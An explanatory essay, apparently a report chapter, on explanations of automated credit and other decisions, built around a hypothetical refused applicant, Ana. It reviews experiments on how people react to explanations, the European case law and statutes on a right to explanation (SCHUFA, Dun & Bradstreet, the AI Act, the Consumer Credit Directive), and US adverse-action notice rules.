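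Freiesleben and colleagues also want lenders to report predictive multiplicity, so that Ana would learn how many equally good models would have approved her. They say the lender should draw those models at random, without looking at her data, because otherwise it could pick only models that refuse her.

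## What recipients learn and do: the experiments

Proofs about what Ana could establish in a dispute assume she reads the lender's letter carefully and concludes only what follows from it. Real people may do neither, so researchers have tested how members of the public and lawyers respond to explanations.

An explanation might affect Ana in four ways. She might feel that the lender treated her fairly, notice that something is wrong, or become able to predict what the model would do with another application. She might also act, by appealing or by changing something before she applies again. The best-known experiments measure whether people feel fairly treated, which is a poor guide to the other three effects.

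### Feeling fairly treated

Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018), in *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, asked people in Britain about invented decisions by computer systems, such as refusing a loan or a promotion, raising an insurance premium or freezing a bank account. Every decision went against the person concerned, and most came with one of four short explanations:

- a list of factors, with a number for the influence of each
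- the changes that would have altered the result
- a similar past case
- statistics about people of the same age, sex, income or occupation.

For example, a driver called Sarah didn't qualify for the cheapest insurance. In the third style, the insurer told her about Claire, a past customer with much the same driving record, who had an accident the following year.

In the first online experiment, 325 people each judged 12 cases. Each person saw only one style of explanation, or none, and rated on five-point scales whether the factors were appropriate, the process was fair and the outcome was deserved. The style generally made no significant difference. In a follow-up, 65 people saw the same applicant turned down by four lenders or insurers, each using a different style. This time, explanations that cited similar cases consistently scored worse than those that stated what would have changed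 the result.

Ana gets one letter, so the first experiment is closer to her situation, although someone who applies to several lenders could make the comparison. This weakens Dodge's argument that people dislike explanations by example, because they seem to dislike them mainly when they can see an alternative.

Another 19 people came to a laboratory and thought aloud about similar cases. One objected that one person's bad performance in the past didn't show that the next person would perform badly. The same participant approved of telling a refused borrower that 2,000 pounds more income would have been enough, because it gave him an alternative. But another participant disliked the exact figures, couldn't see where the cut-off came from and called it "mean".

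In a study by Binns and colleagues, people who said they understood the decision process tended to rate it as fairer, with a correlation of 0.40. The researchers wrote the explanations themselves instead of taking them from a real model, so there was no model to check people's understanding against.

### Noticing that race made the difference

Dodge, Liao and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Models*, tried the same four styles on a real model with a known racial bias. They fitted a simple model to data on defendants scored by COMPAS, using race as one of five features, and being black raised the predicted risk. They also trained a second version on data they had adjusted to reduce this bias. In 23 test cases, changing only the defendant's race would have reversed the first version's prediction.

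They then recruited 160 Americans through Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small online tasks. Each participant judged six defendants, including two for whom the model's prediction had depended on race in this way. For each defendant, participants guessed whether the person would reoffend, saw the model's prediction with one style of explanation, and rated from 1 to 7 how fair the software's method was.

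Two of the styles described the whole model or its data. One showed the weight of each feature, and the other showed the reoffending rate in each group. The remaining two were about the individual defendant. One listed the single changes that would have reversed the prediction, and the other gave the share of past defendants with identical details who had reoffended.

On average, participants rated the race-dependent predictions as less fair, so they did notice the problem. The gap was wider when the explanation was about the defendant than when it was about the model, but only one of these comparisons, between counterfactuals and feature weights, was statistically significant. Participants also gave slightly lower fairness ratings when shown examples than when shown either of the two overall styles, but this difference was not significant. One participant complained that the software had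 compared a defendant with only 22 identical people, of whom little more than half had reoffended.

The counterfactuals worked because they stated outright that a particular defendant would have got a better prediction if he had been white. However, people need a standard to recognise such a fact as a fault, and the counterfactuals lowered the ratings only among participants who already thought it unfair to use race. About a third considered using race fair or were neutral, and they rated the biased model no lower than the adjusted one.

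The experiment's design also helped the counterfactuals, because they listed every single change that would have reversed the prediction. A lender that reports only the nearest change might leave out race. Even in this experiment, the counterfactuals didn't include race for most defendants, whereas feature weights would have shown in every case that the biased model used it.

### Understanding more without deciding better

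To find out whether people can predict a model, researchers have to compare people's beliefs about it with what it does. According to Dodge and colleagues, Kulesza and colleagues did this and found that people understood a system best when its explanations were both truthful and nearly complete. Complete explanations are long, though, and earlier studies had found that length and complexity made people perform worse.

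People can understand a system better and still fail to recognise its wrong answers. Dodge cites an experiment by van der Waa and colleagues in which people received advice from a system. Rule-based explanations slightly improved their understanding of the system. Neither rules nor examples made them better at the task than people who had no explanation, and both seemed to persuade them to follow the advice even when it was wrong. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) summarises similar findings about explanations in ordinary prose, which people tend to believe if they sound plausible, without closely checking their accuracy or logic. The same could happen with the justifications that Górski suggests language models could write for lenders.

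*Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) reports an experiment that tracked people's eyes while they considered an AI system's advice on a shift plan. When the screen showed an explanation, participants looked more at the explanation and less at the plan. They valued the explanations, but they accepted the advice about as often as before and were no more confident in their decisions. The study interprets this as participants reading the explanation instead of checking the plan.

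These participants were using AI advice, which is different from being refused a loan. Reactions to explanations also vary. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), 48 people made parole decisions with AI advice. They agreed with the AI 58.85% of the time without explanations about fairness and 56.61% of the time with them, a difference that could easily be chance. Still, the eye-tracking result suggests that Ana might read the lender's letter carefully and never look at her own bank statements.

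### Nine lawyers and a refused loan

Lawyers should be better placed than most people to say whether an explanation would support a challenge. For *The explanation dialogues*, State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025) contacted about 30 experts on European data protection law. Nine completed a questionnaire, and the researchers held six follow-up interviews of about half an hour each. The experts had to imagine being the internal legal adviser of a bank that used a model to refuse loans. The researchers trained this model on German credit data, and it was right about 81.5% of the time.

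Every expert saw an overall explanation, which averaged SHAP shares over many applicants. They also saw two of three local explanations: SHAP shares for one applicant, a table of altered applications that would have succeeded, and a pair of if-then rules, one for the refusal and one for a different result. They judged each explanation twice, once for a customer the bank had rightly refused as high risk and once for a customer it had refused by mistake.

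| Explanation | Experts who saw it | Could the customer use it to contest the refusal? | Could the customer use it to check that the decision was lawful and fair? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall SHAP | 9 | no | no |
| SHAP for one applicant | 8 | evenly divided | mostly no |
| Altered applications | 6 | yes, by a small majority | mostly no |
| If-then rules | 4 | no, or unsure | divided |

The experts preferred local explanations to the overall one, but generally found all of them hard to understand. One suspected that the overall chart was misleading because it seemed to imply that moving money from a savings account to a current account would improve a customer's chances. Ana faced the same temptation to read feature shares as advice. These results give some support to Wasserman Rozen and colleagues' argument that current methods produce clues for experts instead of reasons for laypeople,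 although here the legal experts struggled too.

They commented on separate outcomes that a single rating would combine. One thought the altered applications would be "great to make a customer happy", since they show how to improve, but couldn't see how they would help anyone assess discrimination. Another said customers could contest a decision even without understanding the explanation, presumably because it at least shows them where to ask questions.

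The experts gave much the same answers for the mistaken refusal as for the correct one. That makes sense if the question is whether an explanation meets a legal standard, because the customer who receives it doesn't yet know whether the refusal was mistaken. But it also fits Freiesleben and colleagues' proof that these explanations rarely show whether a particular decision was wrong.

In the questionnaire, nobody thought the explanations created a conflict of interest between the bank and its customers. Opinions were more mixed in the interviews, where the experts could speak for themselves, and one saw "conflicts in many dimensions". The role they had to play in the questionnaire may have affected their answers. Because there were only nine participants, and as few as four for one method, the table is better evidence of which problems lawyers notice than of which method is best.

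### Fewer appeals

Researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin asked directly about appeals. According to a November 2026 press release from ResponseSource, *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, 859 adults in the UK imagined that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. One group received an explanation of how the AI worked, another received an explanation of how it had reached its recommendation, and a third received no explanation.

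On a seven-point scale, people's intention to appeal averaged 5.26 without an explanation, 4.46 when they learned how the AI worked and 4.33 when they learned how it had reached the recommendation. Confidence that the process was reliable rose from 2.82 to 4.22, and emotional trust in it rose from 2.72 to 3.60. Explanations seem to have built trust mainly by making people feel respected, which accounted for 61 to 72% of the effect.

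Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia also found, in *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, that explanations make automated justice more acceptable. In their two experiments, people thought an AI judge less fair than a human one, but the gap narrowed if the AI judge gave the parties a hearing or made its decisions easier to interpret. People seemed to think human judges fairer mostly because they believed them to be more accurate and thorough, and less because they believed human judges let people have their say.

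### Acceptance or false reassurance

Suppose a letter like the ones in the Dublin study persuades Ana not to appeal. This may be a good result, since people can lose and still think a decision was just. If the refusal was correct, the explanation has saved her a hopeless appeal.

But if the missed payment is a clerical error, she has lost a loan because of the same letter. The press release does not indicate that the researchers varied whether the ruling was correct, and an average alone cannot show which kind of appeal people gave up. In an invented example, a lender refuses 1,000 people, 100 of them wrongly.

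| | Appeals from 900 correct refusals | Appeals from 100 wrong refusals | All appeals |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 270 | 30 | 300 |
| Explanation that helps people recognise mistakes | 90 | 50 | 140 |
| Explanation that only reassures people | 126 | 14 | 140 |

Both explanations cut appeals from 300 to 140. The first leads more of the wrongly refused people to appeal, while the second leads more than half of those who would have appealed to give up. A lender that counted only appeals would consider them equally successful.

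One detail of the Dublin results supports the less comfortable reading. A general account of how the AI works lowered the intention to appeal by 0.80 points, compared with 0.93 for an account of how the AI reached its recommendation, even though the general account contains nothing about the person's own case. Most of the effect apparently didn't require any information about whether this particular ruling was right. Appealing less after learning about the process is reasonable if the process is reliable, since that makes a correct ruling more likely, but the participants had only the explanation to go on. Feeling respected by the court is also valuable, but the court can still have got the facts wrong.

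Even with an explanation, the average intention to appeal stayed above the middle of the scale. The case was also imaginary, so the fall in intention may not carry over to actual appeals.

To distinguish the two readings, researchers would have to give some participants a wrong decision, with evidence that would let them discover the mistake, and count appeals separately for right and wrong decisions. State and colleagues varied whether the decision was correct but didn't measure appeals. The Dublin researchers measured the intention to appeal but apparently didn't vary whether the decision was correct.

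In the meantime, lenders and agencies could make false reassurance less likely. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026), which discusses AI in public agencies, warns against after-the-fact justifications "designed to discourage appeals". It proposes that the system explaining a decision should also tell people how to appeal, when the deadline is, and what further evidence would strengthen their case. Ana's letter could end with, "If you have not missed a payment, send us a statement from your bank within 30 days."

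### Judging someone else's refusal

Almost none of these participants had a personal stake in the decisions they judged. Binns and colleagues acknowledge that their cases were hypothetical and that participants couldn't ask for a human review or appeal, as a real applicant might. Only a quarter of the people in their larger experiment had applied for a loan before. The Mechanical Turk workers earned three dollars for judging other people's risk of reoffending. Someone who has just lost a flat because of a refused mortgage may read the same letter with far more attention, or be too upset to read it properly.

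People judging an invented case also lack the easiest way to find a mistake. Ana knows whether she missed a payment, but the participants who rated Sarah's insurance couldn't notice a false entry in her file because they didn't know the facts about her. These experiments may therefore underestimate how useful a simple explanation is to somebody who can compare it with her own records.

There are also few experiments. Dodge cites Keane and Kenny's survey of 1,102 papers on explanation by example, fewer than five of which adequately tested whether examples helped users. State and colleagues cite another survey, in which only 21% of counterfactual methods had been tested on people. Direct comparisons of overall, local and example-based explanations are rarer still. Dodge and colleagues made one, but with a model simple enough to display its weights, so we can't infer from their results how people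 would respond to a surrogate that is sometimes wrong. State and colleagues used a more complicated model but no past cases.

The Nuffield Foundation's *AI and justice* (2026) finds that the justice system in England and Wales is adopting AI faster than anyone can independently evaluate its effects on the public. PROBabLE Futures, a British project on AI in policing and the courts, is planning mock trials to test whether explanations that convince people in a laboratory remain convincing under cross-examination.

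## European law: the right to an explanation

If Ana lives in the European Union, the law entitles her to certain information about an automated refusal from her lender. Her main rights come from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018. Almost seven years later, the EU's highest court settled that those rights cover the reasons for a single decision.

### The wording and the early dispute

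Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal effects for them or affects them to a similar degree. A lender may still make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, if a law authorises them or if the applicant has explicitly consented. When the lender relies on the contract or consent, it must at least let the applicant ask for a human to step in, give their point of view and contest the decision.

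A company that makes decisions of this kind must tell people so when it collects data from them (Article 13), when it obtains their data elsewhere (Article 14), and when they ask (Article 15). Each time, it must also give them "meaningful information about the logic involved" and tell them what the processing means for them and what consequences to expect.

None of these four articles contains the word "explanation". It appears in recital 71, one of the introductory paragraphs that help courts interpret the regulation but impose no duties by themselves. The recital lists safeguards that should accompany an automated decision, including the right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached after such assessment".

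Goodman and Flaxman predicted in *European Union Regulations on Algorithmic Decision-Making and a "Right to Explanation"* (2016) that the GDPR would effectively create a right to an explanation. Wachter, Mittelstadt and the philosopher Luciano Floridi disagreed in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist...* (2017). They pointed out that an earlier draft had put the right in an article, but that legislators had left it only in the recital. Articles 13 and 14 also require a company to give information before it makes a decision, so that information can only describe the system in general. Article 15 uses the same words, and they concluded that it too covers only the overall logic.

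Selbst and Powles replied in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation* (2017) that information is meaningful only if it helps the person use her other rights, such as the right to contest the decision. They also doubted that one can separate explaining the system from explaining the decision so neatly. Their doubt is reasonable for a formula as short as Ana's, which explains both the system and her own score, but much less reasonable for the weights of a neural network.

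The EU's data protection authorities took a middle position in guidelines revised in February 2018. They said a company should give general information about the factors and their weight "on an aggregate level", but that this information should also help the person challenge the decision. An aggregate weight often doesn't help with a challenge, as Ana's case has shown.

### Whose decision is a bought score?

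Ana's lender built its own model, but many banks, landlords and phone companies buy scores from a credit agency. For years, customers refused because of these scores could not get an explanation from either company. The bank referred them to the agency, and the agency replied that it only supplied a number and that the bank had made the decision. Hubrig (2026) compares this to a game of ping-pong in *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut*, a comment on the German news site netzpolitik.org.

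The case that ended it concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender refused a loan to an applicant, called OQ in the court papers, after SCHUFA gave a negative assessment. OQ asked SCHUFA for information about the stored data and for the deletion of allegedly wrong entries. SCHUFA disclosed the score and outlined its method, but kept the individual factors and their weights secret. The data protection authority of the state of Hesse declined to act, so OQ sued the authority. The administrative court in Wiesbaden then referred the question to the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court.

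As Verfassungsblog (2023) noted, two of Article 22's three conditions were hardly in dispute. Granting credit is the sort of decision Article 22 covers, and SCHUFA produces its scores automatically. The remaining question was whether a score counts as a "decision". According to the Wiesbaden court, an insufficient score led to a refusal of credit in almost every case.

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU held that calculating a credit score is an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on the score when making, carrying out or ending a contract. The judges were worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the credit agency would not have to provide any information, and the bank would have to provide information it didn't have. Under the ruling, the duty to explain falls on the company that has the model.

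### A phone contract for ten euros a month

The next case established what that company must explain. An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer, CK, a contract costing 10 euros a month, because an automated check by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her credit standing insufficient. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a blog post on the case, mentions that her credit score was good. A general account of how low scores lead to refusals would therefore not have helped her.

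In a final ruling, an Austrian court found that the agency had broken the GDPR because it had given her no meaningful information about the logic and hadn't properly justified withholding it. But the court didn't specify what information would be enough, so the court that had to enforce the ruling asked the CJEU what the agency must do in practice.

In its February 2025 judgment, the CJEU described Article 15 as conferring "a genuine right to an explanation", which covers the result as well as the mechanism. That settled the old dispute in favour of Selbst and Powles. According to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the company must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" so that the person can understand which of her data it used and how. The explanation must also be concise and easy to follow, a requirement quoted in datenschutz notizen's *ECJ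 judgement on credit scoring*.

The word "actually" matters a great deal for after-the-fact explanations. Suppose the lender fits the small decision tree from earlier and tells Ana that it approves people who earn at least 44,000 euros. Nobody applied that tree to her application, so it can hardly be the "procedure", and it leaves out her missed payment. The judges didn't discuss surrogate models, though, and a lender could argue that a good enough imitation conveys the "principles".

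The judges also held that a company does not comply by handing over a complex formula, or by describing every step of the calculation, because neither is a concise and intelligible explanation. CK needed a statement that she could read, unlike the teachers in the Houston case, who needed the means to recompute a score. A lender could probably satisfy the CJEU by sending Ana its one-line formula with a sentence about each term, but it couldn't do the same with a neural network.

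The CJEU suggested that it might be suitable to tell the person how far a change in her data would have led to a different result, which is a counterfactual explanation. Wachter and Mittelstadt, two of the three authors who denied in 2017 that the right existed, proposed explanations of this kind in the same year.

The suggestion is helpful but doesn't specify which change the company should mention. Four changes would have got Ana her loan, and "you needed to earn 15,000 euros more" is one of them. Ana can't tell from that sentence that the lender used her payment record, so on its own it seems to fail the court's main requirement, that she can understand which of her data the lender used. A what-if statement is better read as one part of the explanation, alongside an account of the data and their role.

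### Secrets go to a judge

Austrian law used to generally exclude access when it would endanger a company's trade secrets. The CJEU held that the GDPR does not allow such a rule. A company that thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret or another person's data must give the information to the data protection authority or the court. The authority or court weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see.

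Neither the Houston judge nor the Wisconsin court used such a procedure. With it, someone independent looks at the model even if the applicant never does. Its value depends on the judge's access to expert help, and Ana still has to rely on someone else's conclusion about evidence she can't see. Italy's highest administrative court went further in the teachers' cases, but those cases concerned public power, and Ana's lender is a private company.

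Two weeks after the judgment, Austria's data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), wrote to the trade association for financial service providers about its members' duties. In April a Bavarian regional court, the LG Bayreuth (2025), interpreted the right to cover which input data affected a score, how they affected it and with what weight. It held that a credit agency's trade secrets were no obstacle to this right, and that a person may claim damages for the feeling of powerlessness caused by an opaque and uncontrollable process.

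### A refusal has to come first

Later rulings were stricter about who may ask for an explanation. In April 2019 an Austrian mail-order company checked a man's creditworthiness with a credit agency. Companies do this before they let someone pay by invoice or in instalments, and a bad result can lead to an automatic refusal. Two years later the man asked the agency for his data. The data protection authority found that the agency owed him information about the logic of its scoring. In November 2025 the Federal Administrative Court agreed, because such scores are a decisive factor for the companies that buy them.

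The agency appealed, asking whether the right must relate to a particular decision or whether it is enough that the agency might have contributed to one "somehow, somewhere, at some point". On 11 June 2026 Austria's highest administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof, set the judgment aside. It held that a person has a right to an explanation of a score only if the score was behind a specific decision that significantly affected them. The lower court had not found that the mail-order company refused the man anything, and what usually happens to customers could not replace that finding.

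More than seven years had passed since the company looked up his score.

Germany's Federal Court of Justice reached a similar view on 21 October 2026, in four cases against SCHUFA. *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the written judgments use almost identical reasoning. *Auskunft zum SCHUFA-Score* (Pfitzer, 2026) describes the leading case.

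In October 2023 SCHUFA sent a man a table of every score for him that it had passed to its customers in the previous twelve months. The table gave his probability of meeting his obligations and a risk rating for each type of data. When the same bank asked about him more than once, the probabilities ranged from 2.13% to 22.43%, with no explanation of the difference. He also received a "base score" of 20.22%. A court in Chemnitz dismissed his claim for an explanation, but the appeal court in Dresden ordered SCHUFA to disclose the weights of the criteria that influenced his score most and to explain how informative the score was.

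The Federal Court of Justice set that order aside. It agreed that calculating a score is an automated decision, even before SCHUFA sends the score to anyone. But the Dresden court had thought it irrelevant whether the score had actually harmed the man. The higher court held that a score affects someone significantly only if another company relies on it decisively in making, carrying out or ending a contract. SCHUFA says it calculates the base score only to inform the person it describes. If the Dresden court finds this is true, the man has no right to an explanation of that score.

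### Lightning and thunder

A refused customer can rarely prove that a score was decisive, because she doesn't know how the bank works internally. Six German appeal courts had demanded more proof than the Federal Court of Justice now thinks reasonable. It relied on the principle that rights under EU law must be usable in practice, and reduced what the customer has to establish to two facts:

- the agency sent a score to a company
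- at around the same time, that company or an affiliated one made a decision against her about a contract.

The court then presumes that the score was decisive unless the agency casts doubt on this. Pointing out that banks have a legal duty to assess creditworthiness themselves isn't enough, since the duty doesn't show how much weight a bank actually gives the score.

Hubrig calls this the lightning-and-thunder rule. If SCHUFA sends a score and a refusal follows directly, the score presumably caused the refusal. The Austrian claim might still have failed under this rule, because the lower court there hadn't found that any refusal occurred. Both courts require an actual decision, but the German court has made it much easier to connect that decision to the score.

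Hubrig welcomes the rule but objects to the rest. People who only want to know how an agency calculates their score have to wait until they have been refused a loan or a flat. In Hubrig's view, this turns a right to control one's own data into a way to limit damage afterwards. Ana's case supports the objection. If she had known about the extra deduction for recent movers, she could have waited a year before applying. With that extra year at her address and 3,000 euros more income, she would not have been refused.

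Articles 13 and 14 partly close this gap. A lender that automates its decisions knows that it does so when it collects Ana's application, so it must give her some account of the logic before any refusal. The gap is wider for credit agencies, which don't know in advance whether a bank will rely on their score.

### What it means to weigh data types

If a score was decisive, the 2023 letter was not good enough. Pfitzer reports that SCHUFA must explain how it rates each type of data it used and how it weighs the types against one another. Listing the data types with their ratings, on a scale that starts at "++", is not enough. SCHUFA must also address obvious inconsistencies, such as very different scores for the same person, but it needn't disclose a complicated formula or each step of the calculation. The court rejected SCHUFA's general claim that such an explanation would reveal a trade secret,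 because even a real trade secret has no absolute protection.

The data types Rijo lists include general data (date of birth, gender and the number of addresses a person has used in business), past payment defaults, credit activity in the previous year, the use of existing credit, the length of the credit history and in some cases address data. The model uses many more criteria than this. Blasek (2025) reports more than 250 for scores in six industries, and SCHUFA itself regarded over 100 of them as partly hard to explain. A person can read weights for half a dozen groups, but she can't tell from them which entry within a group lowered her score. SCHUFA has since begun to replace these scores with a much simpler points score.

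Even for three features, "how the lender weighs them" has more than one answer. Ana's model gives payment history no fixed weight relative to address, because of the extra deduction for recent movers. The lender could turn her Shapley shares into percentages instead:

| Baseline | Payment history | Address | Income |
|---|---|---|---|
| The five approved applicants | 43% | 32% | 25% |
| All ten applicants | 34% | 48% | 17% |

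Which factor gets the largest weight depends on the baseline, so a court that orders a company to disclose "the weighting" will have to specify the baseline too.

This also shows why one part of the Dresden order was hard to carry out. The Federal Court of Justice thought two phrases in the order were too vague: the criteria that influence the score "most" and the score's "informative value". It sent the cases back so that the claimants could reword their requests. SCHUFA therefore won all four appeals, although the court rejected most of its argument about what it must explain after a real refusal.

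Claimants may have no right to learn about a score's informative value, because the court held that the GDPR does not entitle them to information about how scientifically sound a scoring model is. Ana could learn that her missed payment lowered her score by 25 points, but she couldn't use Article 15 to demand evidence that people like her default more often. The ruling weakens Górski's proposal that lawyers read the right broadly enough to include a justification, at least where the justification is statistical.

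### Uber's drivers

Article 22 covers only decisions "based solely" on automated processing, so a lender might try to avoid it by having an employee approve every refusal with a click. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered a similar situation in April 2023, in a case about drivers whom Uber had removed from its app on suspicion of fraud. Uber said that its staff had made these decisions. For several drivers, the court found that the human involvement was little more than symbolic and held that Uber had to explain the decisions.

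In January 2024 the Dutch data protection authority announced a fine of 10 million euros against Uber, after more than 170 French drivers had complained. The authority found that Uber had made it needlessly complicated for drivers to request their data, partly because the request form was hard to find in the app's menus, and that it hadn't stated clearly how long it kept the data. Neither failure concerned the quality of an explanation. A regulator can establish such failures without understanding any model, but it takes far more work to decide whether an explanation describes "the procedure and principles actually applied".

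### Two newer rights

The EU's AI Act, a 2024 law that sets stricter rules for riskier uses of AI, contains its own right to an explanation in Article 86. It applies when a company or public body bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system, which includes most systems for assessing creditworthiness. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on a person, and she must consider it harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision.

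This right applies even when a person signs off on the decision, because Article 86 doesn't require the decision to be fully automated. The "main elements of the decision" could also include an employee's own reasons, which can't be found by examining only the model. But the article applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right, so it will mostly help people who don't have this right under the GDPR.

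The start date of Article 86 is not entirely clear. Most of the AI Act was due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems of this sort to 2 December 2027 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Article 86 arguably already applies, because it is not in the chapter that contains those duties. But the right exists only for high-risk systems, and the rules that define them are in the postponed chapter, so Ana would be unwise to rely on it before December 2027.

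She has a stronger claim under the 2023 Consumer Credit Directive. A directive takes effect through national laws, and the Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Recht und Verbraucherschutz* (2026) gives 20 November 2025 as the deadline for passing them. The new rules apply to lenders from 20 November 2026. Under Article 18, a consumer whose creditworthiness assessment "involves" automated processing can ask the lender for a clear and comprehensible explanation, which must cover the logic and risks of the processing and its effect on the decision. She can also state her point of view and have the lender review the assessment and the decision.

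The most important word in the article is "involves", because it means Ana wouldn't have to prove that the refusal was solely automated or that a score was decisive. The lender must also tell her promptly that it has refused her. Where relevant, it must tell her that it used automated processing, that she has a right to a human assessment, and how to contest the refusal. She is less likely to give up a justified complaint if the letter includes those details than if it only explains the model. But the directive covers only credit, so it wouldn't apply to CK's phone contract.

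Germany's new scoring provision, section 37a of the Federal Data Protection Act, took effect on the same day. The CJEU's 2023 judgment had raised serious doubts about whether the previous German provision was compatible with the GDPR. An earlier government bill for section 37a lapsed at the end of the parliamentary term. According to Blasek, that bill would have required agencies to disclose the personal data they used, the weights of the criteria that most influenced a score, the informative value of the score and who had received it.

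Two of these items use the same phrases that the Federal Court of Justice found too vague in the Dresden order. A statute can be less precise than a court order because a judge can interpret it later, but a claimant who copies such phrases into a lawsuit may face the same objection. Pfitzer sees informative value as the point on which the new legislation goes beyond the GDPR. If so, German applicants would be the first in this comparison with a right to learn how reliable their score is as a prediction, in addition to why they were refused.

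### Which kind of explanation each duty calls for

| Duty | When Ana can rely on it | What the company must provide | Closest kind of explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 13 and 14 | when a company that decides automatically obtains her data | meaningful information about the logic | overall logic |
| GDPR, Article 15 | after a solely automated decision with significant effects | the procedure and principles actually applied to her data | local, with some overall logic |
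| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18 | when a lender's assessment involves automated processing | an explanation of the assessment, its logic and its effect on the decision | local and overall logic |
| AI Act, Article 86 | after a decision based on a high-risk system, probably from December 2027 | the system's role and the main elements of the decision | local, plus any human reasons |
| Section 37a, lapsed German bill | on request | data used, strongest criteria and their weights, informative value, recipients | overall logic and local |

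None of these duties requires examples. A real neighbour's file contains personal data that the GDPR also protects, and the CJEU sends any dispute over other people's data to an authority or a court. Statistics about groups are safer. According to Rijo's summary of the judgments, SCHUFA matches a person's data against statistical groups of people who had similar data in the past. For such a score, telling someone how often her comparison group defaulted would come much closer to describing "the procedure actually applied" than a similar statement would for Ana's model, which doesn't compare people with each other.

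A letter to Ana that met the requirements of the CJEU and the German judges might read: "We used your income, the missed payment on your record and your time at your address. The missed payment lowered your score by 25 points, 10 of them because you moved less than two years ago. You scored 55 and needed 70. Without the missed payment, you would have scored 80." To satisfy the directive as well, the lender would add that it had used automated processing, and tell her how to get a human assessment and contest the refusal.

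The lender can write this letter because its model is one line long. With a large neural network, the lender could still run the what-if calculation and write the last sentence truthfully. But it would need an explanation method to write the second sentence, and the law doesn't prescribe one.

Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul score explanation methods against the AI Act's requirements, which could help a lender choose software. But a court has to judge a particular letter explaining a refusal. If two runs of SHAP gave different main reasons for the same refusal, a judge couldn't use a good score for the method to decide which letter was right.

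Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues, a group of legal and technical researchers, used several areas of European law, including data protection and product liability, to derive the properties that an explanation needs. In *How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?* (2024), they concluded that each area requires different properties and that existing methods don't fully provide them. The biggest shortcomings were in fidelity and in estimates of how confident one can be in an explanation. If a lender sent the same SHAP chart to a customer, a regulator and a court hearing a liability claim, it could therefore be inadequate for a different reason in each case.

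## United States law: reasons for refusing credit and other decisions

The United States has no general right to an explanation of an automated decision. The Houston teachers and Eric Loomis relied on the Constitution, which binds public bodies and so would not help Ana against a private lender. But if she applied for credit in the United States, the lender would have to give her reasons for a refusal, whether a model or a loan officer made the decision. American lenders have had this duty since the 1970s.

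### The principal reasons

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) prohibits lenders from discriminating on grounds such as race, sex and age. Requiring lenders to state their reasons helps protect applicants from such discrimination, according to Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act*. Under Regulation B, which implements the act, a lender must notify the applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If the lender refuses credit, the notice must either state the reasons or tell the applicant how to ask for them.

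The regulation, as quoted by Chung and colleagues, requires that the reasons be "specific" and "indicate the principal reason(s)". Citing internal policy or a failure to reach a qualifying score is not enough, so "You scored 55 and needed 70" would be insufficient.

Most of the detail is in the official commentary of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator of consumer lending. The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9* contains these rules:

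- The reasons must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored".
- There is no fixed number of reasons, but more than four are unlikely to help the applicant.
- The lender may not leave out a factor that was a principal reason.
- It need not say how or why a factor counted against her. It can write "length of residence" without adding that hers was too short.
- If one factor, such as a bankruptcy, leads to automatic refusal, the lender must name it.
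- If she passes the scoring stage and an employee then refuses her, the reasons must come from the employee's review.

The lender must also name the real factor even when its connection with repayment is unclear, as in the commentary's example of "age of automobile". This should give lenders more reason to drop factors that would seem absurd if disclosed.

### A separate list for the credit score

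A second statute, the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA), applies when a credit agency's information contributed to the refusal. It also covers some decisions about jobs and insurance. The lender must name the agency, and Ana can then get a free copy of her file and dispute any errors in it. If the missed payment is the agency's clerical error, disputing it is her most direct way to remove it, although the FCRA doesn't oblige the lender to reconsider her application.

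Since July 2011, the lender has also had to disclose any credit score it used (Federal Reserve Board, 2011). It must list up to four key factors that lowered the score, or five if one of them is the number of recent inquiries about the person.

These key factors explain the agency's score, while the ECOA reasons explain the lender's refusal. Under the CFPB's commentary, one list can't replace the other. Suppose Ana's lender also bought a score from an agency. The key factors might be high card balances and a short credit history, neither of which is a feature in the lender's model. Ana would receive two lists and have to work out which one to act on. She would at least avoid being sent back and forth between bank and credit agency, which German applicants complained of, because the lender has to supply both lists.

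### From feature shares to reason codes

Lenders call the standard phrases on these notices reason codes. A lender with a complicated model can produce them from feature attributions roughly like this:

1. Calculate each feature's share of the applicant's result against a baseline.
2. Discard the features that helped her.
3. Add together the shares of features that describe much the same thing, such as the number of late payments and the time since the last one.
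4. Keep the groups that lowered her score most, usually no more than four.
5. Replace each group with a standard phrase, such as "length of residence".

The third step can change the main reason. Suppose five features about payment history have shares of −4 each, and time at the address has a share of −9. Time at the address comes first if the lender ranks the features separately, but payment history comes first, with −20, if the lender groups its five features.

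In the commentary's version of the first step, the lender compares the applicant's points for each factor with the average for a comparison group, which can be either all applicants or those who scored at or slightly above the minimum. The reasons are the factors where the applicant fell furthest below the average.

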